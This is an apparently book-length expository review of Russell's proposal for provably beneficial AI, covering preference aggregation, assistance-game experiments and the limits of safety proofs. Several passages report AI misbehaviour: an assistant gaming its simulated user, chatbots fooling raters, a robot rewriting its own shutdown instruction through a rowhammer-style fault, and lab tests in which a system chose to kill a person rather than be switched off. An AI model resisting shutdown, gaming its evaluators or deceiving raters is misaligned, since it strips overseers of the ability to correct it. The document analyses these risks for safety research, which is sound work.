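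This is a good answer to the worry about imposing one culture's tastes, but a rule for acting on eight billion models is itself a moral view, and somebody has to choose it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated the normative question of which values a machine should follow from the technical question of how to express them mathematically, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) summarises his argument. Gabriel also distinguished the minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Russell often sounds like a minimalist, as when he remarks that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. But a machine that maximises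 the realisation of everyone's preferences needs a complete rule for trading them off, which is much closer to the maximalist aim.

### Making Ivan late

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) pointed out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion of the problem has involved one person and one machine. The easiest way to extend this to many people is to give each person a machine that serves only its owner. Rohin Shah illustrates the danger with an example in which Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her assistant arranges for Ivan to be even later. In Russell's version, Harriet has a meeting with the secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, and her machine, Robbie, delays the secretary-general's plane with a computer fault.

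If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will not do this, because her concern for them is one of the preferences Robbie serves. Loyal machines therefore give the biggest advantage to people who care least about others. Russell considers making owners liable for what their machines do, as they are for their dogs, but he expects Robbie would then just take care not to get caught. Even a law-abiding Robbie would push into queues and walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes.

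Shah doubted this. He agreed that laws might fail if one person suddenly had a superintelligent assistant, but thought that if everyone had one, people might go on penalising each other for antisocial behaviour much as they do now. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. He expected other people's robots to watch for violations and work together to discourage them, so there would be no more cheating than clever human servants would cause.

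Russell's argument works only if Robbie can outwit everyone who might catch it. If Ivan's assistant is just as capable, it may trace the fault. Shah thought the outcome would depend on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to detect and punish violations. Hanson was more confident, but his argument depends on most people having machines of similar ability. Anyone with an old machine or none would have much less protection.

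### The Somalia problem

Russell's alternative is a machine that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences. This is a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the greatest total benefit. In his story, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and the robot Robbie tells her that she will have to make her own dinner because it is leaving to help people in Somalia, whose need is more urgent. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and people in Somalia wouldn't benefit.

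Russell suggests that Robbie might owe Harriet some extra loyalty, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for it, or that society might compensate her when it helps other people. Robots could also coordinate so that they did not all go to Somalia at once. Hanson objected that any extra weight for Harriet could bring back the thefts and the queue-jumping. For example, if Robbie pushes ahead of five people in a queue, Harriet saves five turns and each of the others loses one. When everyone counts equally, the gain and loss cancel out, so even slightly more weight for Harriet makes pushing in worthwhile.

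Suppose an hour of Robbie's help does 1,000 times as much good for a starving stranger as for Harriet. Robbie will stay home and cook only if it counts her well-being more than 1,000 times as heavily as the stranger's. With that weighting, it would also do 1,000 units of harm to a stranger to gain one unit for her. Changing the weight therefore cannot both keep Robbie at home and prevent it from doing great harm to strangers for her small gain. A rule might do both, if it let Robbie put Harriet first when choosing whom to help but did not let it harm others for her sake. This is roughly how people judge each other. Russell accepts moral rules only as a means to good consequences, much as a chess program saves effort by using standard openings. He could perhaps defend this rule on those grounds, since people won't buy a robot that leaves or tolerate one that steals.

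### Adding people up

Russell takes much of his ethical theory from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. Harsanyi also proved that an agent acting for a whole population must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, the numbers that measure how desirable each outcome is to them. His proof assumes the usual axioms of rational choice and that the agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in the population is. It does not determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should make them equal.

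The theorem also applies only if everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts. In a version of Russell's example, Robbie is looking after two children, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to go to the cinema and is 90 per cent sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is 90 per cent sure it will be sunny. Robbie promises the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. Both children are pleased, because each sees a 90 per cent chance of getting their way. If it then rains, Robbie acts as though Alice's preferences counted nine times as much as Bob's.

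In the general result that Russell describes, people's weights keep changing according to how well their original beliefs fit events. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, Alex Turner read this as part of Russell's programme and summarised the programme as utilitarianism for everyone on the planet, with a discount for people whose beliefs are wrong. Both children would have accepted the deal in advance, but it is hard to see why Bob should have less say over supper because he misjudged the weather. The discount would be harsher still for people who had been deliberately misinformed.

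Adding utilities also requires a common scale. Alice might value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000. She would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick in both cases, so her choices don't show which is true. William Stanley Jevons concluded in 1871 that nobody could compare feelings between minds, and Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, thought such comparisons had no meaning. The noisy-choice formula does not help, because multiplying all of Alice's values by 1,000 and dividing β by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged. The scale doesn't matter if Robbie serves only Alice, but if Robbie has one lollipop to give to either Alice or Bob, who gets it depends on the scale.

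Russell is much less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow about comparing the strength of different people's preferences. He suggests comparing people's brain activity, or measuring how much they want something in terms of a resource they all have in similar amounts, such as time. For example, Robbie could find out how many minutes Alice and Bob would each wait at an airport for a lollipop. This assumes that a minute matters about equally to both of them, which is itself a comparison of their preferences. But Russell needs only a rough answer, and he expects that people's scales do not usually differ by very large factors.

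### Envy and malice

People also care how others fare, and sometimes wish them ill. In Russell's model, a person's utility is their own well-being plus a caring factor multiplied by someone else's. Suppose Bob's caring factor for Alice is 0.5 and hers for him is zero. When the robot Robbie adds up their utilities, Alice's well-being counts 1.5 times, once in her utility and half in Bob's, while Bob's counts once. If Robbie has £100 to share between them, and each person's well-being rises with the logarithm of their share, Alice gets £60. Russell admits it may seem unfair that Bob gets less because he is nicer. He replies that Bob, as modelled, is content with the result, and asks the reader to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

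Caring factors can also be negative. Suppose three neighbours each have a factor of −0.5 for Bob, and nobody has any other feelings about anyone else. Bob's well-being then has a total weight of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so Robbie will try to make him miserable, even if none of the neighbours is especially cruel. Harsanyi wanted to ignore malicious preferences altogether, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help them hurt another. Russell thinks designers can reasonably put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice" against such preferences.

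Russell considers envy much more common than sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields and one of his children in a flood, but was happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Envy is mathematically similar to malice, because an envious person gains when somebody else loses. But it can be hard to distinguish from a lack of concern. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 for Bob, but loses 0.25 for each unit by which he is better off than she is and gains 0.25 for each unit by which he is worse off. Her utility is then 1.25 times her own well-being plus 0.25 times his, so she would treat him exactly as if she felt no envy and had a caring factor of 0.2.

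Robbie cannot remove Alice's envy from the total unless it knows which of these is right. Russell also warns that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so he does not commit to ignoring them. Whether designers count these feelings or ignore them, they will be making a moral judgement that they cannot derive from people's preferences alone, so Russell's reply to the question of whose values go into the machine is incomplete.

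### Why people might mislead the machine

Robbie may also get less honest information when it serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, studies a robot that acts for people whose reward functions differ. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the total or the reward of whoever is worst off. In the original assistance game, Harriet had every reason to teach Robbie what she wanted, but here she may do better by misleading it, because she cares about her own reward and Robbie acts for everyone.

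Voters face the same temptation. Suppose Robbie is planning a trip for five people and will pick the place with the most votes, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Two people vote for the beach and two for the museum. Harriet, the fifth person, values the park at 0.6, the museum at 0.4 and the beach at 0. If she votes honestly for the park, the beach and museum tie, and the coin toss is worth 0.2 to her on average. If she pretends to prefer the museum, it wins, and she gets 0.4.

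A better voting rule would not remove the problem. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that under almost any rule, the best vote sometimes depends on how other people vote. Fickinger and colleagues applied his theorem to robots that learn from demonstrations. If the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does afterwards, and the robot does not choose at random, the only exceptions are when the robot considers just two possible outcomes or one person decides everything. A related theorem from 1978 places similar limits on robots that use chance. Under any other method, a person's best strategy can depend on what others do, though this does not imply that people will always lie.

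Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people who each demonstrated one route across a small grid. The robot inferred a single reward function from both routes. The second person did best by showing the route she preferred when their interests were similar, but did better by exaggerating her preferences when their interests conflicted. The program that planned her route compensated for the other person's demonstration. For example, if the desired average for some feature of the two routes was 10, and the other person had shown 4, the program set a target of 16 for her route.

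People have less reason to lie about their preferences if they receive the results of the choices they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues modelled this with a bandit game, in which each person takes several turns choosing an option and receives its reward each time. The robot watches and then makes one choice for everybody. In the trip example, Harriet loses 0.2 whenever she takes herself to the museum instead of the park. The final trip can be worth at most 0.6 to her, so she can never gain by faking more than three turns. If she has more than six turns and Robbie counts only the place she chooses most often, she would lose more by changing Robbie's choice than she could gain from it.

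This protection depends on the robot acting only once at the end. If Robbie were going to repeat the group trip 100 times, pretending to prefer the museum would gain Harriet 20, which would outweigh the loss from many more fake turns. A household robot that learns for a week and then works for ten years creates a similar incentive. But Russell wants machines to learn from everything people do, and few people would eat food they disliked for years just to influence a robot.

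Even when people choose honestly, Robbie can still pick the worse option. Suppose two people value the beach at 0.55 and the museum at 0.45, while a third values only the museum, at 1. If each always picks their favourite, the beach gets two votes out of three, but it is worth 1.1 in total and the museum 1.9. Knowing the favourite would be enough if Robbie were serving one person, but to serve all three it also has to know how strongly each of them feels. Fickinger and colleagues proposed a method that gets people to reveal their full ranking by carrying out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. The total value may still fall well short of the best possible, and their guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. They also assumed that each person's values add up to 1, which sidesteps the problem that worried Jevons.

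### Animals and people not yet born

Several commenters on *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the first principle leaves out animals. One called it speciesist and asked why a machine should serve only human preferences. Another agreed that the phrase "human-compatible" was unfortunate, but thought people still had to start from human brains to work out what fairness to other species requires.

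Russell replies in the book that many people already care about animals, so a machine that serves people will take some account of them. Going further would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do, which he considers hard to defend. He expects animals to benefit anyway as decisions become less short-sighted, and says machines would adapt if people came to care more about animals. But he is willing to let machines ignore malice, and a machine that does so cares more about the victim than the malicious person does. If designers may correct human preferences to protect other people, Russell needs a further reason why they may not do so to protect animals.

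Russell comes closest to giving a reason for counting only human preferences when he discusses Robert Nozick's utility monster, a person whose pleasures and pains are so intense that a utilitarian would give that person everything. He observes that people are utility monsters compared with rats, which is why rats count for little in public policy. This could justify giving an animal less weight than a person, but it doesn't justify giving the animal no weight of its own.

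People who do not exist yet raise another difficulty, because machines cannot learn from their behaviour. Russell writes that his machines would follow the current preferences of current humans, but he also lists the treatment of future people among the most important unsettled questions. Some decisions will affect how many future people there are. Maximising total well-being and maximising average well-being lead to the same choice when the population is fixed, but they can lead to different choices when it is not. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion. Two thousand billion people with a well-being of 1 each have twice that total, so a machine that maximised the total would choose the larger population. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. A machine that maximised the average might choose a tiny population of extremely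 happy people. Russell suspects that the theory is missing some fundamental axioms, and wants people to find them before they ask machines for advice on matters such as climate policy, which could affect population size.

### Whether preferences are the right target

These problems arise even if satisfying preferences is the right aim. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it is not. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a machine that learns only the preferences misses those reasons and values. They also think some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them.

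One of Russell's examples shows where he and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree. A careers adviser asks Alice whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner, and she doesn't know. Russell attributes this to her uncertainty about her own tastes, how each career might go, and the future of the local mine. He thinks that if she could watch films of both lives, she would prefer one or be indifferent. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, she might watch both films and still have no answer, because the two lives are good in ways that she cannot weigh against each other. In that case, a machine that assigned each life a number would be attributing to her a preference she doesn't have.

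They also object to adding up different people's preferences. The total may not reflect what is good for people or what is morally acceptable, no machine could feasibly maximise it, and people have reasons to misreport what they want. They would instead have each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which all stakeholders would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to do what a good assistant does. They offer this as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for any part of it.

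Their proposal handles Russell's two hard cases well. A good assistant does not sabotage Ivan's journey, or abandon Harriet before dinner to help strangers who need it more. It is less clear what the standards should be for a machine far more capable than any human assistant, or who would negotiate for animals and future generations. People can also exaggerate in negotiations. Adopting such standards would mean giving up the first principle, but much of the rest of Russell's approach could be kept, because negotiated standards will be vague in places and a machine that is unsure what a good assistant would do still has a reason to ask.

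## Assistance games tested in experiments

The paperclip and off-switch games are small enough to solve with pencil and paper, and for years experiments with assistance games were not much bigger. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) say in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, while their own experiment had more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

### Early experiments

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs together on a small grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only one program, the principal, was told which kind to collect. The two shared a score, gaining a point for each right object and losing one for each wrong object. They had ten moves and could not exchange messages, so the other program, the assistant, had to learn which kind to collect from how the principal moved.

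The principal and assistant together averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to play alone and 4.9 when the assistant could see the target. Woodward and colleagues then deducted 0.4 points each time the principal moved. A principal playing alone then scored 1.2, while the pair scored 3.6. The assistant, which could learn even from the principal staying still, earned 3.2 of the pair's points.

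In another version, each program could see only the squares next to it, and the assistant was told the target in advance in half the games, which discouraged the principal from revealing it unprompted. Without being programmed to do so, the assistant learned to request the information by moving to where the principal could see it, and the principal learned to respond by stepping towards an object only if it was worth collecting.

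Ten people then took the principal's place in a version with pictures of fruit. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with an assistant, compared with 4.6 for assistants playing with their training partners. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, the average was 4.7, so the problem was that the assistant sometimes misread people. Woodward and colleagues also found that pairs of programs developed their own conventions, such as always starting in the same direction, which differed between training runs. The paperclip game had the same weakness, since Robbie could settle on a code that Harriet did not use.

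The principal in these games knew exactly what it wanted, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who learn how much they like each option only by trying it, just as Russell would have to taste durian to know whether he likes it. A robot that knew how these people learned usually helped them choose better. A robot that assumed they already knew their tastes and that their mistakes were merely random could leave them worse off than having no help.

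In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues compared assistance, where a machine learns the reward function while acting, with learning the function first and acting on it afterwards. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites their work for one advantage of learning while acting, that the machine can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions.

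Suppose Robbie is cooking for Harriet and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she likes walnuts and the same chance that she likes coriander. The recipe has optional walnuts but no coriander. Adding walnuts is worth 4 if she likes them and −6 if she doesn't, which averages −1. Without asking, Robbie would therefore leave them out, which is worth 0. If it asks first, it can add them only when she wants them, which is worth 2 on average. The question is worth asking if her annoyance at being asked counts as −0.5. Asking about coriander would remove just as much uncertainty but could not change what Robbie cooks.

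### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, used Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person can see the blueprint of a house, but the assistant helping to build it cannot. They both gain a point for each action that brings the building a step closer to the blueprint and lose one for each action that takes it a step further away. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each location can hold one of nine kinds of block or be empty. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of blocks would look nothing like a house, so the problem is easier than that number suggests. Some useful work, such as digging the foundation, also requires very little knowledge of the blueprint.

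The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could easily build a house when given the blueprint, but as an assistant to a simulated person it contributed nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best of many variants built 7 per cent of the house, and only when the researchers rewarded the assistant solely for its own actions. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

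AssistanceZero, the algorithm they designed instead, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, but an assistant knows neither the blueprint nor what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that takes in everything the two players have done so far and produces:

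- the probability of each kind of block at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- a list of promising actions for the assistant;
- an estimate of the reward still to come.

The first two outputs let the program search without knowing the blueprint. Before each action in training, it simulates 100 continuations. In each one, it tries actions, draws the person's responses from its predictions, and averages the reward over the possible blueprints. The researchers then train the network on what happened and on the true blueprint.

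Suppose the network estimates an 80 per cent chance that a location should contain stone and a 20 per cent chance that it should be empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If the chance of stone were 40 per cent, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant should wait and watch. The program can calculate this without comparing 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, because the reward for each block is separate and it needs only ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 locations. Many human goals can't be split into separate parts like this. For someone who wants a holiday, a flight without a hotel may be worse than nothing.

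Working alone, the simulated person completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80 per cent and the person needed 158 actions. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the benefit came from what the network had learned. When they retrained the network without its memory, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero.

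### Simulating the builder

Training an assistant in simulation requires a realistic simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building a total of 18 houses, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared eight ways of imitating the builders. One program, which pursued the reward with some randomness, much as the noisy-choice formula assumes people do, finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while the real people finished 42 per cent. A program that copied the recordings predicted people's actions much better but finished only 17 per cent, apparently because its small errors accumulated.

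The researchers chose a combination of the two, which searches for good actions but favours those a person would probably take. It finished 44 per cent in five minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure copying did. Assistants trained with the reward-seeking programs performed worst. This is a reason for caution about Russell's third principle, because the usual formula described people badly even in a game where everyone knew what they were trying to build.

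Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident, much as GitHub Copilot completes a programmer's code. For the other, the researchers trained this predictor further to copy the experienced player. All three worked with the improved simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
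|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies the experienced player | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The copying assistant had recordings of an expert helping on only nine houses, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human ratings. They thought this would be hard in Minecraft, where more than half of an assistant's actions are movement and people can't easily judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

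### The study with people

Sixteen people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copying assistant and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average helpfulness ratings were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero in one place as nearly as helpful as the human, but elsewhere they acknowledge a sizeable gap, which fits the ratings better.

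Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest. Russell wants this kind of behaviour from an uncertain machine, and nobody had to program it. No one tried to switch the assistant off, however, so the study is evidence that such a machine can be useful but does not test the argument about deference.

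### Assistants that use language

Companies train their chatbots differently. By 2022, the usual method was to train one model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with that model. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the bandit paper by its first author, calls this much cruder than an assistance game, because no person acts alongside the machine and nothing represents people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it can reward deception, since a chatbot may get a good rating by fooling the rater. Raters also judge one reply at a time, so the chatbot has little reason to ask a question that would help later. Ratings are only part of the training. *Coopshift* (2026) lists the stages for one openly released model, which was trained on human preferences and then rewarded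 for following explicit instructions, solving mathematical problems and writing code that passes tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a chatbot with an assistance game. Each message would be an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge could see the description. It might still gain by fooling the judge, a problem that did not arise in Minecraft, where a computer could compare a house with its blueprint.

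*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to existing language models without further training. In its method, REVOIR, a model lists several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The model then generates possible questions, simulates the user's answers and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort, as Robbie did with the walnuts. Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the researchers, had argued elsewhere that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for AI. The mathematics doesn't require that aim, because the shared reward can measure success at a task instead.

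REVOIR was tested in a simulated kitchen, where it had to cook for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences when it could see examples of other users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

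They also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. Methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one of the language models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, which supports the point about asking only when it matters. In a comparison using a smaller model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while the other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when given more time to reason, without becoming consistently more accurate.

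The users in these tests were language models too. Human annotators checked whether a simulated user should have accepted an answer, and agreed with its decision in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, though a human disagreed in nearly one case in five. They found REVOIR reasonably robust to errors in its model of the user, and named testing with real people as an important next step.

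Training an assistant with a simulated user can go wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user would respond by revealing the next part of its hidden instructions. A real user might just say no, so the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may fail with people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also describes training with simulated users, but the researchers then tested the assistants with real users and measured how much effort the conversations took.

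### What makes larger tests difficult

Computation is still a serious problem. AssistanceZero trained for eight million steps with 100 simulations at each, or about 800 million simulations for one small building game. REVOIR avoids this by looking only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one. The post-mortem's author thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and doubts that the theory was very fruitful. Work on the theory has continued. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, reports the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

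The model of the person may be harder to improve than the computation. Rohin Shah wrote in 2019 that getting such a model completely right sounded extremely hard. He thought a machine's uncertainty might let people correct its mistakes as they arose, but he was not sure this would be enough. In Minecraft, recordings of 18 houses being built were enough to train a useful assistant, but every builder had the same kind of task and could see the blueprint. Recordings of people choosing careers would be much harder to interpret.

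Some researchers train an assistant to increase a person's influence over what happens, rather than to infer a reward function. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a coding assistant increases a programmer's influence by writing the parts that the programmer would predictably write and leaving the real choices to the programmer. It still has to predict people's behaviour, though not the reasons for it, and the researchers tested it only on competitive programming problems.

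The stakes in all these tests were also small, with mistakes such as misplacing a block or getting the milk wrong. The disagreement over fully updated deference is about a machine that is confident, mistaken and powerful enough to resist correction. Carey examined on paper whether people could still stop an assistant with a seriously mistaken objective, but neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this in their experiments.

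## What "provably beneficial" can and cannot mean

An assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft might still behave badly once it is more capable than they are, and testing this would be unsafe. Russell therefore wants a mathematical proof, in advance, that a machine of a given design will be good for people. He calls such a machine "provably beneficial". The proof can't rule out every failure, because it depends on assumptions. If they are false in the real world, he writes in *Human Compatible*, "you've proved something about an imaginary world".

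### The theorem Russell hopes for

Russell sketches the theorem in the book. Its premises would describe the machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, their learning algorithms, and the internal rewards those algorithms optimise. Its conclusion would be that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is almost as valuable to people as the best behaviour possible on any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities.

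The theorem compares the machine with others of equal power because perfect behaviour is almost certainly impossible to compute. Similarly, no existing computer can play perfect chess, but a programmer might still hope to show that a program plays about as well as any program could on the same hardware. The guarantee is probabilistic because a machine that learns can be unlucky in what it observes.

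Such a theorem would imply that people are better off with the machine, or at most slightly worse off. Any machine can do nothing, so the best possible behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing, and a machine that comes close to the best cannot do much worse. The weak point is that the guarantee holds only with "very high probability". If it fails one time in a thousand, the theorem puts no limit on how bad the outcome can be that time.

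The theorem also has to hold however intelligent the components become. In an article for BBVA OpenMind, Russell described the control problem as keeping arbitrarily intelligent systems strictly under human control. Tests cannot establish this, because some of those systems do not exist yet. Russell admits in the book that researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem about really intelligent machines in the real world. In a 2020 keynote, reported in ITU's *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, he argued that provably beneficial AI was not yet possible with current AI frameworks and models.

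### What the proof takes for granted

In the off-switch game, a very small theorem of this kind shows that an uncertain Robbie does best to wait for Harriet's decision. The argument's comparison of averages is pure mathematics, so no event could make it false. The rest of the argument describes Robbie, Harriet and their situation. Within the model, these descriptions are definitions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were free to choose. But if someone builds a robot and relies on the proof, each description becomes a claim about the world.

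| Claim about the world | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The machine chooses whatever it expects to be best for the person | Training has produced a machine with some other aim |
| Its prior gives her real preferences some probability | The designers left them out |
| She knows what she wants and acts on it | She is mistaken, or is misleading the machine |
| The machine can only act, wait or switch itself off | It finds another option, such as changing its own program |
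| The hardware runs the program as written | A chip fails, or someone tampers with it |

Russell was open about how much the model requires of the person. In his slides *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), he wrote that the human knows the value function, putting "knows" in quotation marks, and that she "usually acts according to it".

Engineers also rely on false assumptions. Steel beams bend, but an engineer may treat them as rigid to calculate the forces in a structure. The calculation is a good guide unless those forces would bend a real beam a lot, in which case the engineer has to drop the assumption and calculate again. Russell thinks proofs about AI should improve in the same way, and replacing an infallible Harriet with one who makes mistakes was a step of this kind.

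### How a valid proof can fail

A proof can contain no mistakes in its reasoning and still reach a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the rowhammer attack as an example. Computer memory consists of tiny cells packed closely together. Suppose an engineer proves, from the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program can never change cell 2 because it can write only to the neighbouring cells, 1 and 3. If the program changes cells 1 and 3 rapidly enough, the electromagnetic disturbance can still alter cell 2. The engineer wrongly assumed that writing to one cell leaves its neighbours unchanged.

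Russell gives a similar example from cryptography. A proof that nobody can work out a secret key from the encrypted messages doesn't protect against an attacker who learns the key another way, for instance by measuring how long the computer takes to encrypt them.

The same kind of failure could undo a proof about Robbie. Suppose cell 2 stores the instruction that makes Robbie shut down on command. If Robbie can alter that cell, it has an option that the off-switch game leaves out. Russell acknowledges this problem in the book. Theorems of this kind usually treat a machine's mind as separate from the world it acts on, but the program runs on hardware that is part of that world.

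The comparison with a steel beam also becomes less reassuring here. A beam bends the same way whatever the engineer assumed, but a machine that searches for the highest-scoring action may well find the rare case in which an assumption fails. A more intelligent machine can search more thoroughly, so small errors in the assumptions matter most for the machines that Russell's theorem is supposed to cover.

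### Machines that nobody gave an objective

Many of Rohin Shah's disagreements with the book concern how people will build powerful AI, and so whether designers will be able to choose its objective. Russell thought superhuman AI would need breakthroughs in language and common sense, and that machines would also have to build up knowledge over time as human cultures do, discover how to organise actions into a hierarchy, and decide what to think about next. If researchers had to understand all this first, they might build a machine with explicit beliefs and plans, and an identifiable place for its objective. They could then build in the three principles and try to prove something about the result.

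If powerful systems come from learning alone, as Shah thought possible, nobody inserts an objective into them. Any goal a network ends up with is a by-product of its training and may differ from the objective used to score it. This possible mismatch is called the inner alignment problem. Shah suspected that it would not apply to the kind of AI Russell expected.

The proof describes the best policy for the off-switch game, so it applies to a trained network only if the network follows that policy, including in situations it has never encountered. Suppose researchers train networks on millions of simulated games in which Harriet always stops the robot by pressing a red button. One network might learn to estimate what she wants and treat the button press as evidence, while another might just learn to stop whenever someone reaches for something red. Both would get the same score in training.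 But if Harriet later typed an instruction to stop, the first would probably obey and the second would carry on.

Alex Turner went further in a note he later added to his review of the book on his website, TurnTrout. He now calls it a misconception that reward functions specify a machine's goals. He argues that in many cases a reward signal only controls how strongly each example changes the network: "Reward chisels circuits into the AI." If he is right, even a perfect reward function would not guarantee that the machine's goals matched what the function rewarded.

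In the book, Russell briefly considered machines that nobody understands. If the task were to work out how to control a highly intelligent machine that already existed, he wrote, "we would be toast". He thought that methods guaranteed to produce opaque machines, such as simulating the evolution of programs, were obviously a bad idea. He therefore never claimed that his proposal could make such a machine safe. The proposal's usefulness depended partly on researchers choosing, or being forced, to understand intelligence before they built a superhuman machine.

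So far, events have been closer to what Shah imagined. Most of the investment goes to large language models, which learn by imitating enormous amounts of text. In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), Russell said that nobody knew whether these models had learned internal goals. By February 2026 he was more definite. He told the journalist Amitabh Sinha (*AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*) that systems trained to imitate people were acquiring human-like objectives, including a strong desire to survive. This is very close to the inner alignment problem, since nobody chose survival as the objective. His evidence was laboratory tests in which a system chose to kill a person rather than switch itself off. Such tests show what a model does when given that choice, but they are weaker evidence that it has a lasting desire to survive.

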